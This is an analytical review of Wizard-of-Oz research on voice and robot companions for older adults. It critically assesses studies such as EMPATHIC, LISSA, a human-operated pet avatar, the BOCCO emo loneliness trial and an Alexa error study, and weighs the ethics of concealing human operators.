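A paper might call both versions "a reminder agent". The first tests whether four replies are enough, and Ruth's answer shows that they aren't. The second shows what people might say to an agent that understood them, but much of its appeal comes from one wizard's tact and knowledge of medicines. Neither test establishes whether its result would hold for an automatic speaker. The buttons are also risky, because repeating the reminder would urge Ruth to take a tablet that may be making her fall. The wizard needs a way to stop the session and get her help.

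### The same robot through three interfaces

Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, tested how much the wizard's interface matters. Five wizards each operated a talking robot head for five users. Each user had three five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas, one through each interface, for a total of 75.

With the most restricted interface, the wizard saw video from a fixed camera, read an automatic transcript and pressed buttons for scripted lines, which the robot spoke in a synthetic voice. The second interface added live sound from the user. With the third interface, the wizard wore a virtual reality (VR) headset and spoke freely, and the robot reproduced the wizard's voice, gaze and facial expressions.

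| Average result | Buttons and transcript | Buttons and live sound | VR headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the robot replied (seconds) | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Time the user spent talking (seconds) | 93 | 106 | 123 |
| Changes of speaker at which the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Users' sense of social presence | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Wizard's workload | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Users preferred the VR version on nearly every measure, and the wizards found it the most demanding. But it changed the robot's voice, wording and gestures all at once, so the results can't show which of these changes users liked. The comparison between the two button interfaces is much easier to interpret because only the live sound differed. The pause was four seconds shorter when wizards could hear the user. The headset shortened it by a further 0.4 seconds, which could easily be chance. Live sound also accounts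 for more than half of the total rise in social presence, the feeling of being with someone.

When the researchers asked whether a human could have been controlling any of the systems, users most often suspected the VR version, which was also the most popular. Of all users, 42% suspected it, and about half of those mentioned the voice. The question probably prompted some of this suspicion. Still, some users may have rated the VR robot as good company because they could hear that it was a person.

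The users were 19 to 57 years old, with an average age of 28, so the study provides no direct evidence about older people. A wizard who has only a transcript might interrupt even more often when a user pauses for longer in mid-sentence. The wizards were beginners with an hour's practice, and more training might have made the headset less tiring.

### EMPATHIC: a simulated coach in three countries

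*The EMPATHIC Project* (Torres, Olaso and colleagues, 2019) describes the first 18 months of a European project to build an on-screen coach that would talk with healthy older people about food, exercise and leisure. The team could not wait for the finished software. In tests, the coach's speech recogniser had a word error rate of 26% in Spanish, 36% in French and 52% in Norwegian. Other parts of the coach needed recordings of older people talking to a similar system, and few existed.

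Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, report that 157 people took part in the first recording sessions. The resulting collection includes 153 of them (78 in Spain, 44 in France and 31 in Norway), with an average age of 72. Participants had to live independently and have good hearing and sight, with glasses or hearing aids if necessary. Torres and colleagues had earlier reported different figures, with 176 participants and 68 studies in Spanish, 54 in French and 54 in Norwegian.

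A facilitator welcomed each participant, who chose one of five on-screen characters and then talked to it alone. Each participant had two conversations of five to ten minutes, one to get to know the coach and one about eating habits and goals. The wizard was elsewhere and could see and hear the participant over a live link. The wizard's screen showed a flow chart of the ideal conversation, a list of prepared lines and a box for typing anything else. Software spoke the wizard's text in the participant's language.

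The script assumed that people had goals, but many were happy with how they ate, so the prepared lines ran out. Wizards then had to type more, which was slower, and the coach read their typing errors aloud. Participants, especially in France, felt that the coach collected information without giving advice. This mostly reflected a weakness in the script, which the team could fix before automating anything. Wizards and participants also found that repeating someone's words, as in "You walk 2 hours every day?", kept the conversation going better than saying "interesting", though nobody compared the two systematically.

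Many older participants found the idea of a virtual agent frightening and needed about ten minutes to relax. If the first conversation began before they had relaxed, the recordings captured nerves as well as normal behaviour. Participants talked to the facilitator instead of the coach if the facilitator stayed, but leaving them alone could make them more anxious. The team also had trouble recruiting because it had asked for "healthy" people, and many older people ruled themselves out over minor problems such as slight hearing loss.

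The sessions provided sound and video for training the coach to recognise emotions. Palmero and colleagues' models matched human labels about 68% of the time for sound and 72–74% for video. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) still uses the coach's lines from these sessions, labelled by their purpose, as material for generating dialogue. A system trained on them learns the phrasing of whoever wrote the script or typed the replies. EMPATHIC's wizard sessions worked well for collecting data, but two short conversations per person could not show whether coaching improves anyone's diet.

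### Wizards vary, get tired and answer late

A wizard may behave differently at the end of a long day than at the start, and two wizards with identical training may have different styles. Pettersson and Wik cite a study by Lee, Mott and Lester in which wizards' styles differed despite shared protocols. Using a single wizard avoids differences between wizards but makes the results depend on one person. Using several makes it more believable that the results generalize, but the study may provide less information than its sample size suggests. Suppose 40 people rate an agent, 20 with each of two wizards, and differences between wizards account for just 5% of the variation in ratings. The average rating is then about as precise as one from 20 people who each had a different wizard.

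If the study compares two versions of an agent, each wizard should operate both equally often, so that a wizard who is warm with everyone raises the scores of both. If one wizard runs the first version and another runs the second, the researchers can't separate the effect of the version from that of the wizard. Ideally, wizards also don't know which version the researchers expect to do better.

The wizard's fatigue limits how quickly a study can proceed. An experienced wizard told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage about three sessions a day when she also had to receive and debrief the participants. At that rate, 36 participants take 12 working days, during which the wizard becomes more skilled but also tired. Researchers can alternate the versions throughout each day so that neither gets all the morning sessions, when the wizard is rested. Pettersson and Wik accept that the method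 involves some variation and recommend a programmed prototype for any study that can't tolerate it.

In interviews reported by Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014) in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, researchers and designers mentioned delay more than any other problem. Nine of the 20 named it, while seven named the difficulty of hiding the wizard. People typically reply after about 0.2 seconds in everyday conversation, according to work cited by Miniota and colleagues, so even their fastest interface was slow by comparison. EMPATHIC's participants tolerated delays partly because they thought they were using an early prototype. The system can also fill the gap with an "er" or a half-started sentence. In one study that Pettersson and Wik describe, people found a system that did this more polite and efficient than one that didn't. Because fillers are also part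 of the agent's personality, the study's report should describe them.

Many papers have left out even basic information about the wizard. Of the 54 experiments that Riek reviewed, only about 5% reported training the wizard beforehand, and two (about 4%) reported measuring the wizard's errors. Riek therefore proposed a list of what every paper should report.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Robot | How many and what kind; what it could do; which parts worked automatically and which the wizard controlled; what the researchers expected of it |
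| Users | How many, who they were and how the researchers found them; their instructions; the hypothesis about their behaviour; what they expected of the robot before and after; whether the simulation convinced them |
| Wizard | How many and who they were; whether they knew the hypothesis; what they could recognise and produce, and how the researchers controlled this; training; how the researchers dealt with errors |
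| Study as a whole | Location; what stayed constant; scenarios; whether the study was part of repeated redesign; limitations of the method |

The list was written for studies of robots, but nearly all of it applies to studies of smart speakers. When participants are older, it would help to also report who else was in the room and how often they helped the participant.

### Is it acceptable to hide the wizard?

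Researchers hide the wizard because people may talk differently to a machine than to a person. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* describes a study of this possibility, in which people worked with the same simulated partner but believed it was either a human or a computer. The voice was natural in one case and synthetic in the other, so belief was not the only difference. Concealment also lets researchers study agents that don't exist. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, participants believed an AI was coaching them, but professional coaches supplied the replies. The researcher wanted to know how clients would respond to an AI that could coach like an expert, and feared that a real AI built for the study would soon be out of date.

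But hiding the wizard isn't always necessary. Pettersson and Wik describe an experiment with a simulated assistant called Turvy. The users knew that a person was playing Turvy, yet they were still more brusque with it than with the facilitator, and they talked about it as if it were someone other than the wizard. This suggests that telling participants about the wizard affects a study less than researchers sometimes fear, at least when the wizard sounds mechanical and sticks to the rules.

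Debriefing can correct the belief that the machine worked by itself, and it gives people a chance to ask questions or withdraw their data. Participants in an early language study took the disclosure well, although Pettersson and Wik note that people might react differently after an uncomfortable session. Correcting the belief also matters after the study because, according to *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field*, people who overestimate what robots can do may lose trust when later robots disappoint them. According to the same paper, the field has no standard practice for handling this. Debriefing may not fully correct the belief, however. Miniota and colleagues cite a study in which people's strong prior beliefs about a robot's autonomy were hard to change.

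Participants may tell a machine about incontinence, debts or a son who never visits because they think no person is listening. Debriefing them and deleting the recording cannot undo the fact that the wizard heard them. In *Improving counseling effectiveness with virtual counselors through nonverbal compassion*, young adults described private episodes of anger to an on-screen counsellor while an experimenter watched and listened through a camera and microphone. The researchers say they fully explained the procedures before people consented. In a study this sensitive, the explanation should include who will be listening.

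Dementia makes concealment even harder to justify. A person may not understand the explanation, or may forget it by the next visit, and then cannot use it to decide whether to continue. Family members or staff may agree on the person's behalf, but this can leave the person out of the decision. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) finds that others commonly decide on deception in dementia care without negotiating it with the person concerned.

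There is an ethical argument for using a wizard with people who struggle to make themselves understood. Höysniemi, Hämäläinen and Turkki made this argument about a movement-controlled game for children, whose gestures a person could interpret better than software could. A wizard might likewise spare someone with slurred speech an hour of being misunderstood. This argument doesn't justify hiding the wizard from participants. Researchers could tell them that a team member is listening and helping to run the agent, and repeat this at every visit. The study would lose some realism, but that seems acceptable when it involves private matters or dementia.

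### When an LLM writes the replies

Researchers now use LLMs to prepare for sessions. Miniota and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft their robot's arguments and Google's Gemini to match facial expressions to them, then revised both by hand. This approach lets researchers prepare many more lines with little effort. Extra lines might have helped EMPATHIC's wizards when people had no dietary goals to discuss.

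During a session, the wizard and the model can share the work. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) describes a test of SocraBot, an agent that supports people during a design task. A researcher watched each participant's screen, listened to them think aloud, decided when the LLM should produce a message and could override it. This reduces typing and lets researchers improve the model's instructions under realistic conditions. However, a person is still deciding when the agent speaks and checking what it says. If the wizard rejects 30 of 200 drafts, an automatic version would have sent those 30, so researchers need to log the rejected drafts as well as the messages participants heard.

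An LLM can also replace the human wizard completely. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with LLMs as wizards. They saw advantages in cost and scale, but warned that researchers lacked both guidance on doing this responsibly and systematic tests of how well the models played the part. An LLM doesn't get tired, but it can still depart from its script or answer the same remark differently on two occasions. To answer Riek's questions, researchers therefore need to report the exact model and its instructions instead of the wizard's background and training, and count departures from the script as the error rate.

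At that point the "wizard" is a working prototype. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) asks whether a human wizard still offers any benefit now that LLM prototypes are so easy to build. A human wizard probably adds little for a text companion or a simple reminder, because researchers can test the software itself. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends embedding the model in the experiment, where researchers can structure and record the conversations, instead of sending participants to a public website. A human wizard is still useful when the prototype lacks an ability, such as noticing from Ruth's face that she is confused, or when a wrong reply about medicines could hurt someone.

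Researchers can still conceal parts of a study from participants when no hidden person is listening. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI that imitated human behaviour, but not that it followed particular conversational strategies. The researchers revealed these strategies in stages during a later interview, then offered participants the chance to withdraw their data. In a hybrid study, researchers may need to tell participants about both the model's hidden instructions and the person reading the conversation.

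## Do results from a human-operated agent hold for an automatic one?

Suppose 20 people, Ruth among them, enjoy a week with the kitchen speaker while a wizard answers for it. The company now wants to sell a speaker that runs on software alone, and it reasons as follows:

1. People liked the speaker, or benefited from it, when a wizard operated it.
2. The automatic speaker will behave the same way in the respects that mattered.
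3. So people will like the automatic speaker, or benefit from it.

A Wizard-of-Oz study can support only the first statement. The second is a prediction about software and needs separate evidence. The amount needed depends on what people valued. If Ruth liked the speaker because it reminded her at the right time, a simple timer may do as well as the wizard. If she liked it because it understood that she was skipping a tablet because of dizziness, matching the wizard with software will be much harder. The company may not know which it was, since people who enjoy a conversation can't always say why.

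If the automatic speaker behaves differently, people may still like it, perhaps because it answers faster or because they are glad nobody is listening. But in that case the company couldn't predict this from the wizard study.

### What the software has to match

Human-operated and automatic agents often differ most in how well they understand speech, because most wizards hear participants as well as anyone would. Researchers usually measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. EMPATHIC's wizards could follow people whose words the coach's recogniser would often have got wrong, though recognisers have improved since.

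Even a low word error rate can be misleading. Suppose Ruth says "I did not take the white one" and the recogniser misses "not". Only one word in seven is wrong (14%), but the log records that she took the tablet. An average can also hide large differences between people. The company therefore needs the error rate for the people it expects to use the device, including any with slurred speech or memory problems, and a count of the errors that change the reply.

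Speech recognition is only one of the steps that can fail. Even with an LLM, Blavette and colleagues' robot failed to give a relevant answer about a quarter of the time. If these failures were independent, only about one conversation in 20 would get through ten exchanges without one. A wizard with a decent script would rarely fail that often.

People may tolerate an automatic agent's mistakes better than designers fear. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 pilot by Pou-Prom and colleagues in which 19 people with Alzheimer's disease talked to an automatic robot called Ludwig. Participants generally liked these conversations, although they were shorter and contained more misunderstandings than conversations with a person. This is encouraging for agents meant for pleasant conversation, but less so for those that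 give medication reminders, because a misunderstanding about medication can do harm even if people enjoy the exchange.

Memory is harder to predict, because human operators forget too. In *Evaluation of a Digital Companion for Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Demiris, Thompson and colleagues (2016) gave ten women aged 68 to 89 a tablet showing a cartoon dog or cat for three months. Call-centre staff listened to the women and typed the pet's words, which a synthetic voice read out. The operators worked around the clock and shared notes, so any of them could ask how yesterday's film had been. Some of the women still complained that the pet forgot what they had told it, repeated its questions and had a limited vocabulary. Software that searches every past conversation might well do better than an operator who skims the notes at the start of a shift.

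An automatic agent could reply faster than someone typing, so a Wizard-of-Oz study can make an agent seem slower than the finished product would be. Judging when to start a conversation is a different skill from replying. The pet's operators could see into the room only during a conversation, and only if the woman allowed video, and they sometimes interrupted a nap or a television programme.

Having a human operator does not guarantee empathetic replies. In *Negotiating Relation Work with Telehealth Home Care Companionship Technologies*, Lazar, Thompson and colleagues (2018) analysed interviews from the pet study and included an exchange in which the operator sounds like a bad chatbot. A woman said that she was too hot and might talk later, and the operator recommended drinking water. When she said she couldn't hear because of the fan, the operator answered "Awesome" and then asked about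 her medication. Operators worked partly from scripts, which may explain the reply. A current LLM could easily write something kinder, although people may want more from a companion than kind wording.

Before building anything more, the company could check some of this by playing the recordings from its wizard sessions through the planned software and counting how often the software's reply would have been worse than the wizard's. This works well for the first reply that differs. After that, the conversation would have continued differently, so the recording no longer shows what Ruth would have said.

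### Two agents that moved from wizard to software

The week-long Wizard-of-Oz study by Vardoulakis and colleagues was an early step in a project to build an "always on" companion for isolated older people. According to Demiris and colleagues, it identified topics that people liked to discuss with the agent and general principles for designing later agents. The project then put an autonomous agent in the homes of 14 older people, also for a week. One version started the conversation when a motion sensor detected someone nearby, and the other waited for the person to begin. Acceptance and satisfaction were high, and the version that spoke first reduced loneliness more.

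This is a sensible use of a wizard. The researchers used the wizard sessions to decide what to build and then tested the automatic agent separately, so their evidence that people accepted it doesn't depend on the wizard. The motion sensor also let them test the decision software would have to make about when to talk, using much less information than a person has.

The project does not show how much the agent's quality dropped when the researcher stopped choosing its replies. The two weeks used different tests, so the agent could have done well in both despite a large drop. The comparison between the two automatic versions is also weak. If each person used only one version, each group had about seven people, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than one and a half standard deviations. The version that started conversations may also have worked simply because people talked to it more.

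LISSA's developers compared a wizard-operated version with an automatic one. LISSA is an on-screen woman who helps people practise conversation by chatting about everyday topics and giving feedback on behaviour such as eye contact and smiling. The team first ran one session with each of 25 older adults, in which a wizard selected LISSA's lines. They then used those conversations to write the automatic version.

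*Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (Razavi, Ali and colleagues, 2019) compared transcripts of eight wizard sessions and eight automatic ones, all from first-time users. Six research assistants rated LISSA's side of the conversation from 1 to 5, using shuffled transcripts with identifying details removed. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming these describe the eight transcripts in each group.

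| What the raters judged | Wizard | Automatic | Plausible difference, automatic minus wizard (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.7 | 3.9 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| Encouraged the user to take part | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.8 to 1.0 |
| Stayed on track | 3.8 | 4.3 | −0.6 to 1.6 |
| Relevant | 3.8 | 3.8 | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| Understood the user | 3.8 | 3.9 | −1.0 to 1.2 |
| Polite and respectful | 4.2 | 4.3 | −0.9 to 1.1 |

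None of the differences was statistically significant. In a later paper, *Discourse Behavior of Older Adults Interacting with a Dialogue Agent*, Razavi, Schubert and colleagues (2022) take this to imply that automatic conversations are "of comparable quality" to those with a wizard. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Even if the automatic LISSA were a full point worse at understanding people, on a scale that spans only four points, this study would probably not have detected it. To show that two versions are about equally good, researchers need to decide in advance how much worse the automatic one may be, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger gap.

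The 2019 paper is also inconsistent about the number of ratings. It states in one place that at least three assistants rated each transcript and in another that each of the six assistants rated three transcripts. The first would require at least 48 ratings, but the second gives only 18. The assistants rated the conversations from text, so they couldn't judge an awkward pause or a flat voice.

A better reason to believe that LISSA still worked once automated is that the software's task was narrow. LISSA asks nearly all the questions, three to five on each topic, and the software uses each question to interpret the answer. If LISSA asks whether someone has seen the new Star Wars film and they answer "Yes, I have", patterns turn this into the full sentence "I have seen the new Star Wars movie". Other patterns then use that sentence to select a comment. The team could prepare for likely answers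 because it had already heard 25 people talk to the wizard. This argument is much weaker for a companion that lets people talk about anything.

Nine people went on to use the automatic LISSA in 72 recorded sessions, mostly at home. Their answers averaged about 43 words and grew longer over the sessions, which suggests that they hadn't given up on being understood. But the change in topics may also explain the longer answers, because people generally said more about personal subjects. The early topics included pets and the weather, while later ones included life goals and growing older.

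The automatic version was also tested in a small randomised trial, reported in *Aging and Engaging* (Ali, Hoque and colleagues, 2020). Ten people were assigned to use LISSA eight times over four to six weeks, and nine others received reading material and videos about conversation skills. Nine of the LISSA group completed the programme. At the end, the LISSA group had fewer problems with nonverbal communication than the control group, but the researchers found no significant difference in verbal communication.

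This result supports the coaching software, but it isn't good evidence about the automatic conversation. In the wizard study, software already produced the feedback on eye contact and smiling, and it agreed with human judgements 72% of the time. The wizard supplied only LISSA's words. The improvement in the trial was in the behaviour that the feedback targeted, so the feedback software may have produced most of it. One of the two raters also knew who had used LISSA.

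### When people want to know the operator

LISSA's team could at least try to automate everything its wizard did. But software cannot reproduce one attraction of the pet avatar, which was that the women knew people were operating it. The researchers had told them so at the start.

The design hid the operators behind one cartoon and one synthetic voice, but the women soon worked out that there were several of them. One learned to recognise an operator by their sense of humour. Another asked questions that she knew some operators wouldn't answer, to reach the one she wanted to talk to. At her last interview, she wanted to say goodbye to each of them. A third felt that a couple of the operators really knew and cared about her.

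Some of them were much less interested in the pet itself. When one woman asked it how it was, it replied that it had been dreaming about chasing rabbits. "I'm a grown woman; I'm not a little child," she told the researchers. An LLM could talk about rabbits and imitate an operator's sense of humour. But if a woman enjoys getting to know a particular person, an automatic agent would lack something that mattered to her, even if its transcripts were identical to the wizard's.

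The operators' presence also had drawbacks. Several women disliked answering personal questions from people who weren't allowed to say much about themselves. One came home tired and still felt she had to be gracious when the pet started talking. Others tried not to disturb operators they imagined were asleep, or worried about getting them into trouble with the company. Software might spare people this sense of obligation, and someone who finds company tiring might prefer it. Most of the women did not want to keep the pet after three months, so an automatic version would not necessarily do worse than the human-operated one.

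*Negotiating Relation Work* studied women in independent living communities who mostly had people to talk to and who knew others in the study. Someone more isolated, or with more advanced dementia, might care less about who was typing. The difference between human and automatic agents still had practical relevance. Lazar and colleagues inferred from press reports that the company planned to replace its operators with AI once it could, and it had already increased the number of scripted answers.

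The women's test scores are even weaker grounds for predicting what the replacement would do. Demiris and colleagues had no comparison group, and two of the ten women withdrew, including one with more advanced impairment who couldn't fix the device by herself when it stopped working. Among the eight who stayed, the average change on a 30-point test of cognition was 0.13 points. The group's average rose from 21.9 to 23.5 almost entirely because the later average left out the two who withdrew.

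Studies like this one, in which people operate the agent, can easily be mistaken for evidence about machines. *Rehabilitation, the Great Absentee of Virtual Coaching in Medical Care*, a review, describes a three-month study of a pet avatar on a tablet, apparently this one, as a study of a "conversational agent", and concludes that relations between a human being and a machine are social. The women in the pet study were largely relating to other people. A hospital study of an avatar from the same company is titled *A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams*, but according to its methods section, live staff see, hear and speak with each patient, guided by software. Anyone collecting evidence on automatic agents has to read as far as the methods to find this out.

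### The BOCCO emo trial

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a randomised controlled trial in and around Tokyo, gives much firmer evidence that a human-operated agent can help. The trial recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone, scored at least 6 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 12, and had no cognitive or physical impairment. A computer assigned 36 of them to four weeks with a talking robot called BOCCO emo and 37 to a control group that received nothing until the study was over. The analysis includes the 68 people who finished, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 64 were women.

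When someone spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read out. Operators worked in shifts, day and night, and followed a guide. The robot also delivered messages that nobody had to write at the time, including greetings, quizzes and reminders about meals, medication and appointments. Family members could send messages for it to speak. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, or about 150 over the four weeks, though this could vary from one a day for one person to 18 for another.

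| Outcome | Change with the robot | Change without it | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80, lower is better) | −3.7 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0–25, higher is better) | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depressive symptoms (0–24, lower is better) | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Contacts with friends and relatives per month | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

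The researchers also found no clear difference in laughter, self-rated health, confidence in managing health or trust in other people.

Loneliness was the main outcome, and because participants were randomly assigned, the service probably caused it to fall. The effect was modest, at a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase treated a difference of 7 points as meaningful, based on an earlier trial of a robotic seal, and the whole confidence interval falls short of that. Participants also knew which group they were in. Staff from one of the companies that provided the service handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robot, which may have led some participants to answer more favourably.

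The trial supports the claim that, for women in their eighties who live alone in Tokyo, four weeks of messages from attentive strangers, spoken by a robot that also sets quizzes and gives reminders, probably reduces loneliness somewhat compared with no service. The number of contacts with friends and relatives did not change, but that measure excluded the operators, who gave the robot group a lot of new human contact.

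Murayama and Takase acknowledge that human operators may have made the conversations feel less mechanical, but argue that many participants described experiences similar to those in studies of fully automatic robots. They conclude that their findings are likely to apply to a broader range of social and communication robots.

The written comments offer some support for this. The researchers sorted them into 42 items, and 20 of these concerned daily routines or mental stimulation, which the robot provided largely through programmed reminders, greetings and quizzes. An 84-year-old woman said that just having the robot around made her feel calm, and she might have felt the same if software had written its replies. But a 90-year-old said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, whereas talking to this one felt like talking to a person. An 89-year-old was happy to talk with her daughter and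 grandchildren through it. The largest group, 17 of the 42 items, was about emotional support and connection, where the operators probably mattered most.

Similar comments can't show that an automatic robot would reduce loneliness by a similar amount. People can call both a pet and a daughter "company" but get different things from them. The researchers did not analyse the conversations, for privacy reasons, so nobody can check whether the people who became less lonely were those who confided in the operators or those who liked the quizzes.

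### The two missing groups

Two more groups would have settled much of this. One would have used the same robot, reminders and quizzes, but with software writing the replies. The other would have talked to the same operators by telephone.

| Comparison | What it would estimate |
|---|---|
| Operators through the robot, against no service | The effect of the whole service, which the trial measured |
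| Operators through the robot, against automatic replies through the same robot | What the operators add |
| Operators through the robot, against the same operators by telephone | What the robot adds |
| Automatic replies through the robot, against no service | Whether an automatic robot helps at all |

A council with a limited budget might prefer to pay for operators and skip the robot if telephone calls worked as well as a human-operated robot. If automatic replies did too, the council could offer the service to far more people. Both could be true, because either a friendly voice or a robot with quizzes might be enough to make someone who lives alone feel less lonely.

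The telephone group would be harder to design than the automatic group, where only the source of the replies would have to change. A call reveals the operator's own voice. Calls also usually last longer than messages to a robot, so the researchers would have to decide whether to match the number of contacts, the minutes of conversation or the operators' working time. They would need another way to deliver the reminders and quizzes, too.

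Such a trial would need to be larger than the original. Given how much individual scores changed in Tokyo, a trial with about 50 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting another difference of 3.1 points. If automatic replies achieved half the benefit, the gap between the two robot groups would be about 1.5 points, and detecting it would take roughly 200 people per group. A trial with 34 per group would probably find no significant difference, and someone might then report that the software was as good as the operators.

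Participants should know whether a person or software is writing to them, so the two groups would differ both in the replies they get and in whether they know that someone has read their messages. This is no problem for a council choosing between the services, because its residents would experience both differences together. Researchers who want to separate the two without deceiving participants could add a group in which an LLM drafts each reply and an operator reads the message, checks the draft and sends it. If that group did as well as the one with fully human replies, while the automatic group did worse, having an operator read the messages would matter more than having one write the replies.

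## What happens when an agent is placed in homes and care facilities?

In a field deployment, the agent must work over the household's own internet connection, usually with no researcher in the room. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots in people's homes, which lasted from two days to four years. In 23 of them, problems such as malfunctions, lost connections and poor speech recognition hindered use of the robot. A deployment therefore tests an agent together with everything that keeps it running, including repairs by the researchers.

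### Four weeks with Alexa

Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon Echo Dot speakers in 15 homes for four weeks to study how older people's conversations with the voice assistant Alexa go wrong. Nineteen people aged 66 to 94 took part, including four couples.

Recruitment was slow for the home study in Mahmood and Huang's *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024). Flyers and university contacts brought in few people, so the researchers approached about ten community centres. Three replied, and one became a lasting partner. Eight of the 15 homes were in independent or assisted living facilities attached to a community centre. Such a partner makes later recruitment much easier, especially once participants start inviting friends, but friends tend to have similar lives and opinions.

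The first visit took about 90 minutes. A researcher explained the study, obtained consent and interviewed participants about what they already thought of voice assistants. This interview has to come before the demonstration because people can't reliably recall their expectations afterwards.

During installation, participants chose where to put the speaker, and the researcher set up the app, their voice profiles and two helpful settings. One setting gave people longer to finish a request, and the other let them ask a follow-up question without saying "Alexa" again. Finding the home's Wi-Fi name and password sometimes took half an hour. Someone who sets up the same speaker alone may never find those two settings, so the study tested an Alexa that was better configured than the ones many people have at home.

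The researcher also taught people to set alarms, make lists, play music and ask questions, and left a printed guide. Such teaching can change the result a lot. Mahmood and Huang noticed that people who had owned several Echo speakers before the study still didn't know many of the features, but one newcomer said she kept discovering new uses because "you kept feeding me things".

At the end of the first week, the researcher phoned to ask about technical problems. Zubatiy and colleagues now talk to participants in their study of Robin, an LLM agent they built, every week instead of relying on one interview at the end. Weekly conversations catch details that people would forget by the end of a month. They also remind people of the agent, and Mahmood and colleagues saw use rise briefly after such reminders, so researchers should log the date of every call.

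Researchers should also log repairs. One participant's audio recorder failed, and the team lost all her recordings. If a smart speaker goes unused for a week, researchers cannot tell from the usage log alone whether its owner lost interest or the router broke.

After four weeks, the researcher returned for an exit interview about what had been useful, enjoyable or difficult, and collected the speaker unless the household wanted to keep it. The two visits took about three hours per household, or 45 hours in total, and transport cost roughly $500.

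### A device for finding things out

Halfway through the month, the team added a ChatGPT-based feature as a "technology probe". *Technology Probes* (Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues, 2003) introduced this term for a simple working device that researchers leave with people for a while to learn about them, test whether the technology works outside the laboratory, and get ideas for what to build next.

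In one of their probes, three households of an American family wrote more than 120 notes on shared digital sticky notes over six weeks. Both sets of grandparents could see everything, but wrote only to the parents and children, never directly to each other. In interviews, the family said this was normal, because the grandparents got on well but rarely needed to talk. The notes also showed how much effort went into arranging childcare. What the researchers learned about the family would matter for any later device, even if nobody used digital sticky notes again.

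A probe has few functions, leaves people free to invent uses, and stays the same throughout the trial, whereas designers keep improving a prototype as people use it. Researchers may leave out a useful function to see what happens. The sticky notes had no delete button, and one grandfather was so worried about mistakes that he drafted his notes on paper first.

Hutchinson and colleagues also expect a probe to change how people behave, so its log is not a record of their lives before it arrived. A probe is good for discovering uses and obstacles, but it isn't designed to measure how much better one agent is than another. This matters when interpreting the ChatGPT results.

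### One request in four

Amazon's Alexa logs sometimes contain only "Text not available" or "Unknown" in place of a request, and they omit what people mutter afterwards. Mahmood and colleagues therefore built a recorder that switched on when it detected the speaker's blue light and stopped ten seconds after the light went off. They combined the recordings with the logs to get 2,552 turns, each consisting of a request and Alexa's response.

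Something went wrong in 632 of these turns, or about one in four.

| What went wrong | Errors | Fixed on the next try |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa got the words right but the intention wrong | 204 | 27% |
| Alexa could not do what the person asked | 130 | 11% |
| Alexa got the words right but gave no response | 57 | 18% |
| Alexa failed for an unknown reason | 15 | 27% |
| Alexa missed, cut off or wrongly transcribed the request | 139 | 35% |
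| Alexa switched on by accident | 15 | 7% |
| The person used the wrong wake word, such as "Alexis" | 49 | 31% |
| The person did not finish the request | 23 | 57% |

Most of the errors were not caused by Alexa mishearing words. Of the 88 reminder requests that failed, 69 came from people trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. They said things like "Thank you" or "I got it", but Alexa required a command such as "Stop". A laboratory task card that told people to say "Stop" would have hidden this problem. The company with the kitchen speaker would want to know about it, because Ruth is likely to thank the speaker too.

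The team classed saying the wrong wake word, "Alexis", as a human error. A designer could just as well call it a device fault, since the device detected the word but then did nothing.

People fixed only a quarter of the 632 errors on the next try. Many of those errors were failed attempts to fix an earlier one. Counting each chain of attempts as one problem gives 346 problems, of which people eventually solved 46%.

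Mahmood and colleagues call one in four the "true error rate" because their recorder caught failures that ordinary logs miss. Even this figure is probably a little low, because the recorder depended on Alexa's blue light and usually captured nothing when Alexa didn't respond at all and the light stayed off. The weekly error rate stayed between 20% and 30% with no clear improvement, so a month's practice didn't seem to help much.

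### Did ChatGPT help?

The new feature, an Alexa skill (an app that people open by voice), sent users' questions to ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers added it remotely at the start of week three, sent instructions and demonstrated it by phone. Only four of the 15 households used it, mostly on or around the first day.

These households produced 64 turns with the ChatGPT skill, and 20 of them (31%) contained an error, compared with 176 of 414 (43%) when participants asked ordinary Alexa for information. Even if every turn were independent, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 24 percentage points in ChatGPT's favour to 1 point against it. The uncertainty is larger than that because all 64 turns came from four households, which may also have been the most confident ones.

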